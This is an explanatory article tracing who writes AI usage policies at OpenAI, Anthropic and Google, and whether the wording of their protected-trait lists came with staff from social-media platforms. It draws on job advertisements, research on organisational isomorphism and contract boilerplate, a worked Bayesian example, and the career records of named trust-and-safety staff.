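# Who writes AI usage policies, and how much of their wording came with staff from social-media platforms

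## What AI usage policies are and which staff write them

An AI usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is a developer's set of binding rules on what people may do with its AI products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, prohibit using ChatGPT or the company's other services for real-money gambling or academic dishonesty, and people who break the rules may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, its AI model, including through other businesses' products. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to the Google products that refer to it. All three prohibit child sexual abuse material, fraud, harassment and the facilitation of self-harm.

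Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's policies differ on hate. Anthropic forbids users to discriminate on the basis of "race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, or disability". This is a protected-characteristic list, which names the traits on whose grounds a rule forbids hate or discrimination. The word "including" precedes the eight traits, so they are examples and the rule can cover others. Google forbids "Hatred or hate speech" without listing any traits. OpenAI has only the phrase "hate-based violence", in an item on terrorism and violence. Studying these lists therefore requires reading the companies' older policies and related documents as well as their current rules.

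Writing such rules is the job of trust and safety, the profession that sets and enforces rules against abuse of online services. A Facebook employee who decides what counts as pornography in a user's feed, for example, works in trust and safety. The profession developed separately at different companies. According to *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, Google's teams emerged largely from efforts to stop people manipulating its search rankings and to police advertisements, Facebook's dealt with harmful posts by users, and marketplaces such as Amazon were mainly concerned with fraudulent listings. So "platform experience" can mean different things, and only some of it involves rules on hate.

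The team that drafts a company's rules for users of its products is usually called product policy. Such a team decides, for example, which cybersecurity tasks ChatGPT users may ask for help with. Public policy is a separate team that deals with governments. The two sometimes work together. In the job advertisement *Product Policy Lead, Generative AI*, Google expects the lead to reach outside opinion-formers through its "Government Affairs and Public Policy team".

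Model behaviour policy is separate from usage policy and covers what the model itself should say or refuse. For example, Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids users to solicit methods of suicide, while model behaviour policy covers how Claude should answer a person in distress. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its staff worked on that question with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, so that Claude would respond with some nuance and not simply refuse to engage. Different people may be responsible for the two kinds of rule. Anthropic's job advertisement *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* is for a manager of several policy teams, who would work alongside a separate "alignment training team that owns Claude's character". The division seems less clear at Google, where the product-policy lead drafts "model-level policies" with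 DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

### From a risk to a published rule

A team called Safeguards designs Anthropic's Usage Policy. It includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Anthropic lists the team's vacancies in its recruitment system under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", so "Safeguards" is a newer name for the older profession of trust and safety. Anthropic's descriptions of the team and its job advertisements together show the stages a rule goes through from start to finish, although the stages surely overlap in practice.

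Safeguards staff start work on a rule by identifying a risk. They consider whether misuse could cause physical, psychological, economic or societal harm, or harm individual autonomy, and ask how likely the misuse is and on what scale it could happen. Anthropic calls this a Unified Harm Framework and describes it as a lens rather than a formal grading system. Testing reveals other risks. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, evaluators concluded that the tool could increase the production and spread of spam, and the team added new detection methods and a way to disable it for suspicious accounts.

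Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists "representation and discrimination" among the societal risks that the company assesses at this stage. Its testers check whether mentioning a person's gender, race or religion biases Claude's answers about jobs or healthcare. That explains why the company would want a rule on discrimination, but not why the rule lists these eight traits. Anthropic's account of its Safeguards team does not describe how anyone chose them.

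Next, a policy specialist writes the text. Anthropic usually calls this person a Policy Design Manager. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being* lists the duties as drafting new policies for emerging capabilities and uses, testing existing policies for gaps and ambiguities, reviewing flagged content, designing evaluations of the model, and explaining the rules to colleagues. Each specialist has a subject. The well-being manager deals with mental health, delusions and emotional attachment to the model, while Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Harmful Persuasion* describes a "policy owner" for influence operations and related risks. A usage policy therefore probably has a different drafter for nearly every section, and a former platform employee who wrote the rules on fraud may have had no part in the rule on hate.

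One of the manager's duties in the well-being advertisement is to keep up with "new and existing AI policy norms and standards" and use them in making decisions. An earlier Anthropic advertisement, *Policy Design Manager, Child Safety and Emotional and Psychological Harm*, lists the same duty. A conscientious drafter would presumably read other developers' published rules as part of this, so wording could pass from one company to another without anybody changing jobs.

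Outside experts then look for weaknesses, a step Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing. Specialists in fields such as terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health identify areas of concern, and testers give the model difficult prompts to check its answers against the policy. Anthropic says the findings directly shape its policies, but its published example is a change to the product. After the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, helped it test answers about the 2024 US election, the company added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source of voting information. The example doesn't show how often outside experts change the wording of a policy.

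Company lawyers also comment on the policies while they are being drafted. In an advertisement for an attorney, Anthropic asks the lawyer to work with the policy teams on the "design and iteration of usage policies", including how the policies translate into detection and enforcement. Anthropic's *Product Counsel, Safety* describes a similar partnership.

Once a rule is in force, enforcement staff find the cases it handles badly, known as edge cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards Policy Analyst* (2025) describes a job that involves building review systems, examining flagged content, enforcing the policies and reporting gaps to the policy design team "based on real enforcement scenarios". TSPA's *Policy Development*, the trade association's guide to rule-writing, gives the example of a seemingly simple rule, "No nudity". The rule bans photographs of breastfeeding, so the company adds an exception.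 The exception then allows fetish images of adults, so the company narrows it to the feeding of a human child. For a protected-characteristic list, the equivalent edge case would be abuse aimed at a group whose trait the list leaves out.

Much of this detail is not public. TSPA distinguishes the rules that a company shows its users from its enforcement guidelines, the longer instructions that reviewers follow. Companies have mostly kept the guidelines confidential, partly because abusers could use them to find loopholes and partly because legal departments fear lawsuits over more specific language. A company that publishes a list of eight traits may therefore have pages of internal definitions for them, and two companies with identical public lists may apply them differently.

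Finally, the drafters revise the text. OpenAI's public changelog has 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026, and in *We're updating our Usage Policies* OpenAI says its reasons are to avoid excessive restriction and better protect users. New wording does not always mean a new rule. When Google rewrote its policy in December 2024, it stated in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language and adding examples, without new policies or changes in enforcement. It did, however, add language allowing exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses.

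### Whom the companies look for

Anthropic's advertisements suggest that platform experience is not the only route into these jobs, so a familiar phrase cannot be assumed to come from transfer by staff (wording that reaches a new employer because someone who used it elsewhere writes it again). For the well-being post, the company invites researchers, clinicians and other subject experts as well as trust and safety professionals, and it prefers an advanced degree in clinical psychology, psychiatry, social work or a related field. It also wants someone who can write "psychometrically valid definitions for emerging phenomena", a skill more typical of researchers than of moderators. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) requires deep expertise in weapons systems and lists trust and safety or product policy experience at a technology platform last among the preferred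 qualifications.

Even for the well-being post, Anthropic still asks for platform skills, including experience of drafting product or user policies and an understanding of how hard it is to apply them at scale, "including in the content moderation space". In the earlier child-safety advertisement, which addressed candidates as early members of the team, those were the main qualifications, and the person hired would develop subject expertise on the job. These few advertisements suggest, but don't prove, that a platform background mattered more when the team was young, which is also when many of its rules were probably first written.

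The link to platforms is closer on the enforcement side. Anthropic requires at least three years in trust and safety or similar work for one enforcement post on sexual exploitation. Its head of enforcement previously led several policy areas at YouTube, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy biography *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Enforcement staff report gaps to the drafters, so they can influence the wording without writing it themselves.

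Job advertisements are limited evidence because they show whom an employer hoped to hire, and the person who took the job may have had a different background. None of the posts above is specifically for hate or discrimination. The closest is the head of policy design, whose teams cover radicalisation among other harms.

At OpenAI, the equivalent staff work in the Product Policy team. According to OpenAI's *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*, this team "develops, implements, enforces, and communicates" the policies on use of the company's services. One team therefore handles both drafting and enforcement, whereas Anthropic advertises them as separate jobs. The cyber post is open to people with five years in security engineering, threat intelligence, trust and safety or several other fields, and candidates "do not need to have held a formal policy title". Here too, a career at a social-media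 platform is one of several routes into the job.

Google does not identify who drafts its Prohibited Use Policy in the documents cited here. *Sharing our policy development process*, which covers all of Google's products, says that the company creates product policies after careful research and consultation with experts and, "when appropriate", considers relevant laws. David Graff, writing as vice-president for trust and safety, presented the company's hub for product policies in *Announcing the new Transparency Center*, and Google's *Product Policy Lead, GenAI* places a generative-AI policy post in the same department. For a more junior role, Google's *Product Policy Specialist, Generative AI* (2025) asks for five years in a policy, legal, trust and safety or technology environment and prefers a law degree, an MBA or a master's. It is reasonable to infer that these staff draft the Prohibited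 Use Policy.

### Contracts without by-lines

A usage policy binds users because they accept a contract that includes it. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, its agreement for corporate customers, "refer to and incorporate" the Usage Policies, so a customer who signs the terms accepts the policies too. Anyone who uses the Gemini API, the service through which developers build on Google's models, also agrees to the Prohibited Use Policy, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Contracts can also bind users of models that a developer releases for others to run. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) takes its definitions from the terms of use for a set of medical models and forbids users to let anyone else break the rules.

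Lawyers have their own reasons to care about wording, because a vague term is harder to enforce and a term that departs from the law may cause trouble later. They also raise statutory requirements during drafting. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* is an advertisement for a lawyer to lead compliance with the UK Online Safety Act, the EU Digital Services Act and the EU AI Act, among other rules. If a lawyer asks a drafter to match a statute's language, the result may look like a platform's policy simply because the platform's lawyers made the same request.

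Usage policies carry no authors' names. OpenAI writes as "we", Anthropic mentions its Safeguards team but no individuals, and Google did not sign even the notice of its 2024 rewrite. Readers have to infer authorship from evidence such as when people joined a company, what they have said in interviews, and how the text changed while they were there. The specialists may not have written the first version. TSPA observes that founders and early product or operations teams usually write a platform's first rules, often using boilerplate templates or mirroring an established provider's policies.

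Similar wording alone is weak evidence that a list in an AI policy came from a social-media platform. OpenAI's cyber job advertisement ends with an equal-opportunity notice that bars discrimination against applicants on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sexual orientation and disability. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists all five too, but OpenAI's notice concerns hiring and refers expressly to legally protected characteristics, so its list can be explained without the involvement of a former content moderator. Caste is a more interesting word to trace because it appears in Anthropic's list but not in OpenAI's notice.

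## Four ways a list's wording can reach a new company, and how to tell them apart

The word "caste" could have entered Anthropic's list in at least four ways. A drafter who had applied a rule on caste at a social-media company might have brought the word along (transfer by staff). A drafter with no such background might have found it in another company's public rules (copying from published text). A lawyer might have asked for it because a statute or treaty names caste. If another company's lawyer did the same, the two companies would have a common legal source, even though neither had looked at the other's rules. Or the policy team might have discussed whether "ethnicity" already covered caste and decided to name it separately, as part of deliberate drafting in which they considered alternatives and had a reason for each item.

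More than one of these explanations can apply to the same list. A new employee might propose the list she used in her last job, and her colleagues might review it, drop one item and keep the rest. The wording came with her, but her colleagues also chose it deliberately. If she checked the exact words on her old employer's public page, she copied published text as well. So it helps to ask separately where the words came from, who brought them, and whether anyone considered them before publication.

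### Why organisations grow alike

The sociology paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. It argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause. It called the process isomorphism and described three forms of it.

Coercive isomorphism stems from political influence and from an organisation's need to appear legitimate. For example, a company may name disability in its rules because a regulator expects it to. Mimetic isomorphism, a standard response to uncertainty, occurs when one organisation imitates another. A start-up writing rules for a product nobody has used yet faces this uncertainty, and TSPA's remark that founders often mirror an established provider's policies fits the pattern. Normative isomorphism comes with professionalisation, as members of one profession take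 the same idea of good practice to different employers.

Wording that comes from a shared legal source mostly reflects coercive pressure, and wording copied from published text mostly reflects mimetic pressure. Normative pressure is the closest match for wording that staff bring with them, but it is broader, because a drafter can learn the usual list of traits at a conference or from a trade association's guide without having worked at a platform.

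Deliberate drafting has no obvious counterpart among the three, though DiMaggio and Powell describe a related paradox in which rational people make their organisations more alike as they try to change them. Two policy teams that each think carefully about hate may well settle on nearly the same traits, so a conventional list is not proof of careless drafting.

Powell later said the paper had led to interest in how hiring and the movement of staff change an industry, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) criticised earlier models for treating a practice as essentially unchanged while it spreads, when organisations often adapt it. A list that moved from a platform to an AI developer might therefore have lost or gained an item on the way, and a test that required identical wording would miss it.

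### Clauses that lawyers reuse and cannot explain

The closest evidence on how wording passes from one legal text to another comes from research on boilerplate, the standard clauses that lawyers reuse across contracts. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott (2013) studied the pari passu clause in government bonds, which is meant to rank a debtor's creditors equally. Lawyers had good reason to clarify the clause after a court gave it a novel reading that alarmed the bond market, but they didn't try to in over 90% of the contracts that followed. According to the law review site Jotwell's discussion of the book, most of the practitioners had no coherent and consistent explanation of the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. The opening chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, quotes a lawyer whose firm had a computer program that let junior associates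 produce a contract in three and a half minutes.

Rote reuse can also preserve accidental wording. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi et al., 2017) argues that once a clause has lost its meaning, random variations in its language can appear and persist. New York courts issued a series of troubling decisions on one variant of the pari passu clause starting in 2011, but meaningful revisions did not appear until late 2014. An odd word with no function can help trace a text, because two drafters are unlikely to choose it independently.

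Drafters' own accounts of where their wording came from can be wrong. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2012), in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, compared interviews with corporate lawyers against a data set of contracts and found that the lawyers' stories about the clause's origin were inaccurate. The stories also often portrayed lawyers as doing little more than rote copying, which was untrue. An interviewee who says "we just took Facebook's list" of an AI policy could be wrong in the same way, even though admissions tend to sound reliable.

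The contract-drafting consultant Adams (2014) notes in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* that no evidence from the time shows what the pari passu clause was originally for. A dated draft or a comment in the margin would be better evidence than a recollection years later, though interviews are still better than guesswork. West (2024), a practitioner who has written widely on merger contracts, complains that scholars who never speak to drafters cannot know for sure why drafters do what they do.

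The badly drafted clause that West campaigned against is the best parallel to a protected-characteristic list, because it is also a list. It names the kinds of damages that one party cannot recover from the other, such as "consequential", "special", "indirect" and "punitive" damages. West suspected that some of the items had come into merger contracts from construction and supply contracts, where they made more sense. In *Consequential Damages Clauses* (2024), Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues examined 1,050 contracts from 2010 to mid-2023 and interviewed more than 85 lawyers. They found an average of 4.7 items per clause that senior practitioners considered harmful, ambiguous or redundant.

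Many of these items were copied. One lawyer described how an attorney finds a stranger's contract in a public filing, thinks "dang, that looks good", and reuses it in a jurisdiction with different laws.

Around 2015, senior lawyers set out to reform the clause through articles, seminars and mock negotiations. In contracts for private-company mergers and acquisitions, the average number of ambiguous items fell from 2.4 to 1.5. The most harmful items, such as an exclusion of lost profits that could leave a buyer unable to recover what it had paid for, fell from 0.84 to 0.45. Other commercial agreements, which the reformers had not targeted, averaged 5.3 problematic items before and after. This comparison makes it fairly likely that the campaign caused the change, although Chowdhury and colleagues could not rule out every other cause.

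The reform spread through the profession. Lawyers sent West's articles to the other side when negotiations stalled, and one sent an article to Sara Duran without knowing she had co-written it. Many firms deliberately redrafted their contracts at the same time, and the contracts grew more alike.

Redundant items mostly survived. "Exemplary" damages are the same as "punitive" damages, but the simple averages showed no significant fall in such duplicates after 2015. One lawyer explained that "No lawyer will risk going to Lawyer Jail by taking out some provision" that might turn out to matter. A single list can therefore mix items chosen deliberately with items kept because nobody would risk removing them, so the four explanations have to be tested on each item separately.

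The parallel is limited because a usage policy should be easier to correct than a merger contract. Two parties negotiate a merger contract under time pressure, whereas one company writes its usage policy alone and can edit it at any time. But removing a trait from a rule on hate could look like permission to attack people who have it, so drafters probably find it much easier to add traits than to remove them.

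### What employees take with them

Research on staff mobility supports the general idea that people carry knowledge to new employers. In *The Routine May Be Stable but the Advantage Is Not*, Aime, Johnson and colleagues (2009) used football statistics to study what happens when key employees join a competitor. According to the paper, even a superior organisation can suffer because departing employees take strategic knowledge with them and rivals learn the organisation's routines.

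The effect seems to depend on the kind of employee. *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* traced job histories between firms and found that a firm could raise its productivity substantially by hiring information technology workers from a structurally diverse network of firms. The study found little benefit from such diversity for all other workers, and suggests this is because technology workers bring new practices with them. Policy drafters presumably belong with the other workers, but that category is very broad, and productivity figures would not show whether a company had borrowed a list of traits.

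Hiring someone also doesn't guarantee that the new employer will use what they know. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* warns that companies need a strategy for integrating new expertise and that existing ways of working can hinder this. *Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries*, a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, says that knowledge about when prior experience enriches a new employer is limited. These studies make transfer by staff plausible, but none of them measures wording, so a career move from Facebook to an AI developer is at most evidence that someone had an opportunity to bring wording with them.

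### What to look for

We can tell the four explanations apart only if they imply different evidence. The table shows what a reader should expect to find if each one alone explained a list's wording.

| Explanation | Timing | Unusual terms | Order of items | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer by staff | The wording appears after someone arrives from the source company | Shared with the former employer, possibly including unpublished terms | Similar, with slips if the drafter wrote from memory | The drafter mentions earlier work, or nobody gives a reason |
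| Copying from published text | The wording appears after the source is public, with or without a new hire | Shared with the public version available at the time | Usually the same as in the source | Drafting notes link to the other company's page, or nobody gives a reason |
| Common legal source | The wording appears after a law changes or the company enters a new market | Present in the statute as well as in both lists | Often the same as in the statute | A lawyer cites the law |
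| Deliberate drafting | The wording appears after an incident, a test or a consultation | Suited to the product's own problems, and possibly absent elsewhere | May follow the drafters' own grouping | Notes give a reason for each item and mention rejected alternatives |

Timing is most useful for ruling people out. Someone who joined a company after its list first appeared did not bring that list. Joining before the list appeared is much weaker evidence that someone did bring it, because companies tend to hire policy staff when they are about to launch a product and need rules for it. A new hire and a new list will therefore often arrive together even if the new hire copied nothing. Publication dates can also mislead, since a draft may have existed for months before it was published. The version histories cover how each developer's list changed and who worked there at the time.

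Common traits such as race and religion are little help in tracing a list's source because almost any list would include them. An unusual trait is more useful, unless a statute relevant to both companies names it. Shared omissions can also help. If two lists both leave out age while most comparable lists include it, the omission needs explaining as much as a shared extra word would.

When two lists put their items in the same order, the match is stronger evidence of a connection if that order is unusual. Eight traits can be arranged in 40,320 ways, so two lists would almost never match exactly if drafters ordered the traits at random. But drafters don't, and if most of them put race near the beginning out of habit, many independent lists will start alike. An open-ended list also gives the reader a distinctive closing phrase to compare, such as "or any other identifying trait".

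Recorded reasons are the best evidence of deliberate drafting, especially if they date from before publication. A reason written later may only justify wording the company had already inherited. A lack of recorded reasons is weak evidence against deliberate drafting, because companies seldom publish their drafting notes. Records also have to be specific, since a note that the team "reviewed industry practice" could describe either copying or careful choice.

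Wording can also spread through a classifier's labels or a model's licence, and a drafter who borrows from these may not know which company used the words first.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show how much a shared term is worth. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose two companies' lists contain the same unusual term, which had a 90% chance of appearing in the second list if that list was derived from the first, and a 10% chance if its drafters worked independently. The term is then nine times as likely to appear if the second list was derived from the first, which is a likelihood ratio of 9.

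How far this should move a reader depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose the odds of derivation were 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

(1 / 3) × 9 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of derivation, a probability of 75%. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 400 such pairs of lists, 100 second lists would be derived, and 90 of those would contain the term. The other 300 would be independent, and 30 of those would contain it. So 120 second lists would contain the term, and 90 of them, or 75%, would be derived.

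This result depends heavily on the 0.1 probability of finding the term in an independent list. If both companies followed a statute that names the term, that probability might also be 0.9. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 3. A reader therefore needs to check the relevant statutes before treating a shared term as a sign of borrowing.

The strength of a match also depends on how many terms the reader compared. Someone who compares ten unusual terms, each with an independent 0.1 chance of appearing in an unrelated list, has about a 65% chance of finding at least one match by coincidence. Reporting that match without the nine failed comparisons would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A reader also can't multiply by 9 again for every further shared term, because two terms that usually appear together in policies provide little more evidence than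 one.

Even a sound match doesn't show who did the borrowing. If the list was derived from the first company's, either a former employee of that company wrote it again or a stranger copied it from the public page. The term has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the reader began by dividing the 25% for derivation equally, each possibility started at 12.5% and now stands at 37.5%. Both are three times as probable as before, and the term gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

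To tell whether a former employee of the first company or a stranger drafted the second company's policy, a reader needs evidence that is more probable in one case than in the other. Unpublished wording would be the strongest evidence. Suppose the policy reproduced a definition from the first company's confidential enforcement guidelines, and the probability of this was 0.2 if a former employee drafted it and 0.01 if a stranger did. The likelihood ratio would be 20, so even odds would become 20 to 1 in favour of the former employee. A leak of the guidelines would weaken this inference considerably, since a stranger could then have read them. Such matches are also likely to be rare, because the public lists are short and seldom define their terms. If only public wording matches, the case that a particular person brought it has to rest on evidence from outside the lists, starting with where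 that person worked and when.

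## Career records: who moved from platforms to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Dave Willner is the person most likely to have carried a list of traits from a social-media platform to an AI developer, if anyone did. He joined Facebook in 2008, first helping users reset their passwords and then becoming one of its original moderators. According to his Stanford University fellow biography, he wrote Facebook's first systematic content policies and built the team that has maintained them since. He left in 2013, advised several start-ups, and joined Airbnb in 2015 to build its Community Policy team. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he worked for OpenAI as a consultant and then became its first head of trust and safety.

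### OpenAI

Willner became OpenAI's head of trust and safety in February 2022 and announced in July 2023 that he was leaving, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023). He said the job's growing demands were affecting his family life. He therefore led the team for about 17 months, including when ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

OpenAI had rules for its users before Willner ran the team. Its public changelog starts in February 2021, and at least one other employee joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for developers building on its models. Any list of rules that OpenAI published before Willner arrived as a consultant did not come from him. When he arrived is uncertain by several months, because Stanford University says only that it was after he left Airbnb in 2021.

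Willner left Facebook in 2013, so he knew its rules from the inside only as they stood then. If a list from his time at OpenAI contains a trait that Facebook added later, he didn't learn of it while working at Facebook. He could have learned of it from Facebook's public rules, from former colleagues or at Airbnb, but then the wording would have reached OpenAI less directly.

By December 2023 OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and had replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item relaying a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the safety of the underlying models. Safety Systems seems the most likely of the three to have inherited the usage policy, though the item does not confirm this.

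Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy until January 2026. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired her after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her views on the planned adult mode or any other issue she might have raised. Thubron says her LinkedIn profile lists a job on Meta's "production team" and seven years at Palantir, a data-analysis company. The Meta job was presumably in product development rather than writing content rules, so a count that treated all former Meta employees as former moderators would wrongly include her.

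John Buckley and Brian Fishman, two more recent recruits, did work on content rules. Buckley leads child safety policy in OpenAI's Product Policy team, and Fishman works there on preventing people from using AI for violence or to manipulate political systems. People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer* describes both careers.

Buckley came from the LEGO Group, where he was head of child rights and safety. Before that, he led child safety policy work at Google, and at YouTube he oversaw enforcement on child safety, YouTube Kids and livestreams across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Earlier, he handled investigations and policy on child sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate images at Facebook and Instagram. Fishman was Facebook's senior director for counterterrorism, dangerous organisations and content policy, and later co-founded Cinder, which sells trust and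 safety technology.

People Matters, a human resources publication, is the only source here for the two appointments, and it gives no start dates. Both appointments were public by the beginning of July 2026. If the two people joined OpenAI that year, as seems likely, they could not have brought any of the wording it published before 2026, but they could have influenced later revisions.

OpenAI also recruits from outside the technology industry. Sarah Yager became its first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026, after 30 years of work on military matters. According to *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026), she brought in international experts to test how the models answered prompts about high-stakes situations, and engineers adjusted the models in response. Most of this is model behaviour policy, and nothing connects her with drafting the usage policy.

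Yager wants AI companies to use human rights agreements as the baseline for their definitions. She thinks the companies are trying to "reinvent the wheel" on moral questions that those agreements have already answered. Human rights treaties list protected traits, so a drafter who took her advice would be drawing on a common legal source.

### Anthropic

Vinay Rao became Anthropic's head of trust and safety in September 2023, according to The Org's *Vinay Rao*. The Org, a directory of company staff, is a weak source, but it gives dates that more reliable biographies omit. Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao* calls him a former head of Safeguards, probably the same post under the team's newer name. He has since become chief technology officer of ROOST, which builds open-source tools for safety teams.

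Rao had spent most of his career on systems for finding abuse. At YouTube he led analytics, detection and regulatory compliance reporting, and before that he built safety systems at Airbnb, at the payments company Stripe and in Google's advertising and web-spam operations. At Anthropic he led the development of detection and enforcement systems. He presumably had authority over the people who wrote the rules, but his biography does not say he drafted them. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, six months before he arrived, so its first rules for users probably predate him.

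Willner and Rao, the first heads of trust and safety on record at OpenAI and Anthropic, were probably colleagues at Airbnb for a while. According to The Org, Rao left Google in April 2015 and returned in June 2018. Tech Policy Press puts his Airbnb job before YouTube, so he was probably at Airbnb between those dates. Willner worked there from 2015 to 2021, and for part of that time he was also responsible for quality and training in Airbnb's Trust team. A phrase that appears in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies could therefore have come from Airbnb, though someone comparing only those policies might conclude that one company had copied the other.

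Alex Sanderford's job is closer to the drafting. She is head of trust and safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic and leads its working group on election integrity, according to Aspen Digital's *Alex Sanderford*. At TikTok, she built the Integrity and Authenticity policy area from scratch. Before that, she spent a decade in national security, writing for policymakers and briefing them on foreign governments. The biography is undated and doesn't say when she joined Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether she was there when the list of eight traits first appeared.

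Ryn Linthicum also came from TikTok, where they led the global policy team for mental health. They now run Anthropic's user well-being policy, which covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*. Linthicum has a master's degree in clinical psychology. Anthropic later asked for this combination of platform work and clinical training when it advertised the well-being post.

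Colleen Mearn, the head of enforcement with a YouTube background, also worked at the audio app Clubhouse. According to her McCourt School of Public Policy biography, she led trust and safety operations there and built out its policies, moderation procedures and regulatory compliance plan. At YouTube, she worked on harmful and dangerous content, medical misinformation, and the rules on which videos can earn money. She started out as an FBI intelligence analyst specialising in terrorism in the Horn of Africa.

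Three of these four Anthropic staff wrote policy for a platform, which suggests that Anthropic relied heavily on platform experience for senior posts. But it has also recruited more broadly, and for its head of policy design it would accept subject expertise from academia, clinical practice, civil society or government as well as from trust and safety. No public biography identifies who wrote the rule on discrimination, and that person may have had any of these backgrounds.

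The lawyers are even harder to find. Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Responsible Deployment Policy Lead* and the company's advertisements for counsel mention cooperation between the policy and legal teams, but no career record cited here names a lawyer who worked on a usage policy at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is a large gap, because a lawyer who had moved from Facebook's legal department could bring wording with them as easily as a former policy manager could, and would be much less visible.

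### Whether "migration" fits Google

Google owned YouTube and had a trust and safety department long before it had a generative-AI product. It could have existing staff write the new rules, and it now advertises generative-AI policy jobs in the same department. None of the biographies cited here is of someone who joined Google from a rival platform to write its AI rules.

Staff move around inside Google. Rao worked on its advertising and web-spam problems before returning to a job at YouTube. David Orr, a product manager who worked on teaching computers to understand human language, became director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Stanford Law School's *David Orr*. A policy specialist could presumably move from YouTube's hate-speech rules to the Gemini rules in the same way. That would still bring platform experience to an AI product, but "reassignment"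 describes it better than "migration".

A phrase from YouTube's confidential enforcement guidelines in an OpenAI policy would point strongly to a former YouTube employee. The same phrase in a Google AI policy would show only that two teams in the company shared documents, since anyone in the department might be able to copy it from the guidelines.

"Migration" does fit the people who left Google. Rao went directly to Anthropic, Buckley reached OpenAI via LEGO, and Orr went to Anthropic, where he runs Safeguards. Ashley Zlatinov led public policy work on generative AI at Google and now leads Anthropic's Product Public Policy team, according to IAPP's *Ashley Zlatinov*. Her team brings policy considerations into product development, but it is a public-policy team rather than a product-policy team.

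### Researchers and moves between AI developers

Orr came to lead Safeguards from an AI laboratory, whereas Rao had come from platform enforcement. On his profile page, *Dave Orr*, he describes his earlier job as safety work at Google DeepMind. In the discussion below *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post, he wrote that he had joined a few weeks earlier. The post refers to stricter protections that Anthropic had already activated for Claude Opus 4, so he can't have arrived before spring 2025. The advertised work involves detecting help with weapons and cyberattacks, and requires machine-learning expertise but no safety experience.

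Orr also said that he was "meaningfully influenced by things that Anthropic did" while he still worked at Google DeepMind, though he was discussing technical protections against misuse, not the wording of rules.

Job titles in this area can mislead. Mrinank Sharma headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, which develops technical measures such as monitoring and automated testing, but the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* gives his title as "Safeguards Lead". He joined after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and resigned after two years. Nothing in that career suggests he had dealt with a platform's rules on hate.

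Andrea Vallone's work was closer to rule-writing. During her three years at OpenAI, she set up a research team called Model Policy and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She moved to Anthropic in January 2026 and reports to Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024.

Vallone spent her last year at OpenAI working on how a model should respond to someone who shows emotional over-reliance or early signs of mental distress. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026) quotes her calling this "a question with almost no established precedents". If she is right, a former platform employee had no existing rule to bring along, and the drafters had to work out a new one. For hate speech, copying would have been easy, because platforms had been writing rules on it for more than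 a decade.

Staff have moved between OpenAI and Anthropic in both directions. *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* (Provenance Brief, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI appointed Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness. In July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that another senior safety and policy executive was about to leave OpenAI and that several former staff had already gone to Anthropic. Neither report connects these moves with the wording of a usage policy, but the moves mean that platform wording could reach an AI developer second-hand, through someone who had never worked at a platform.

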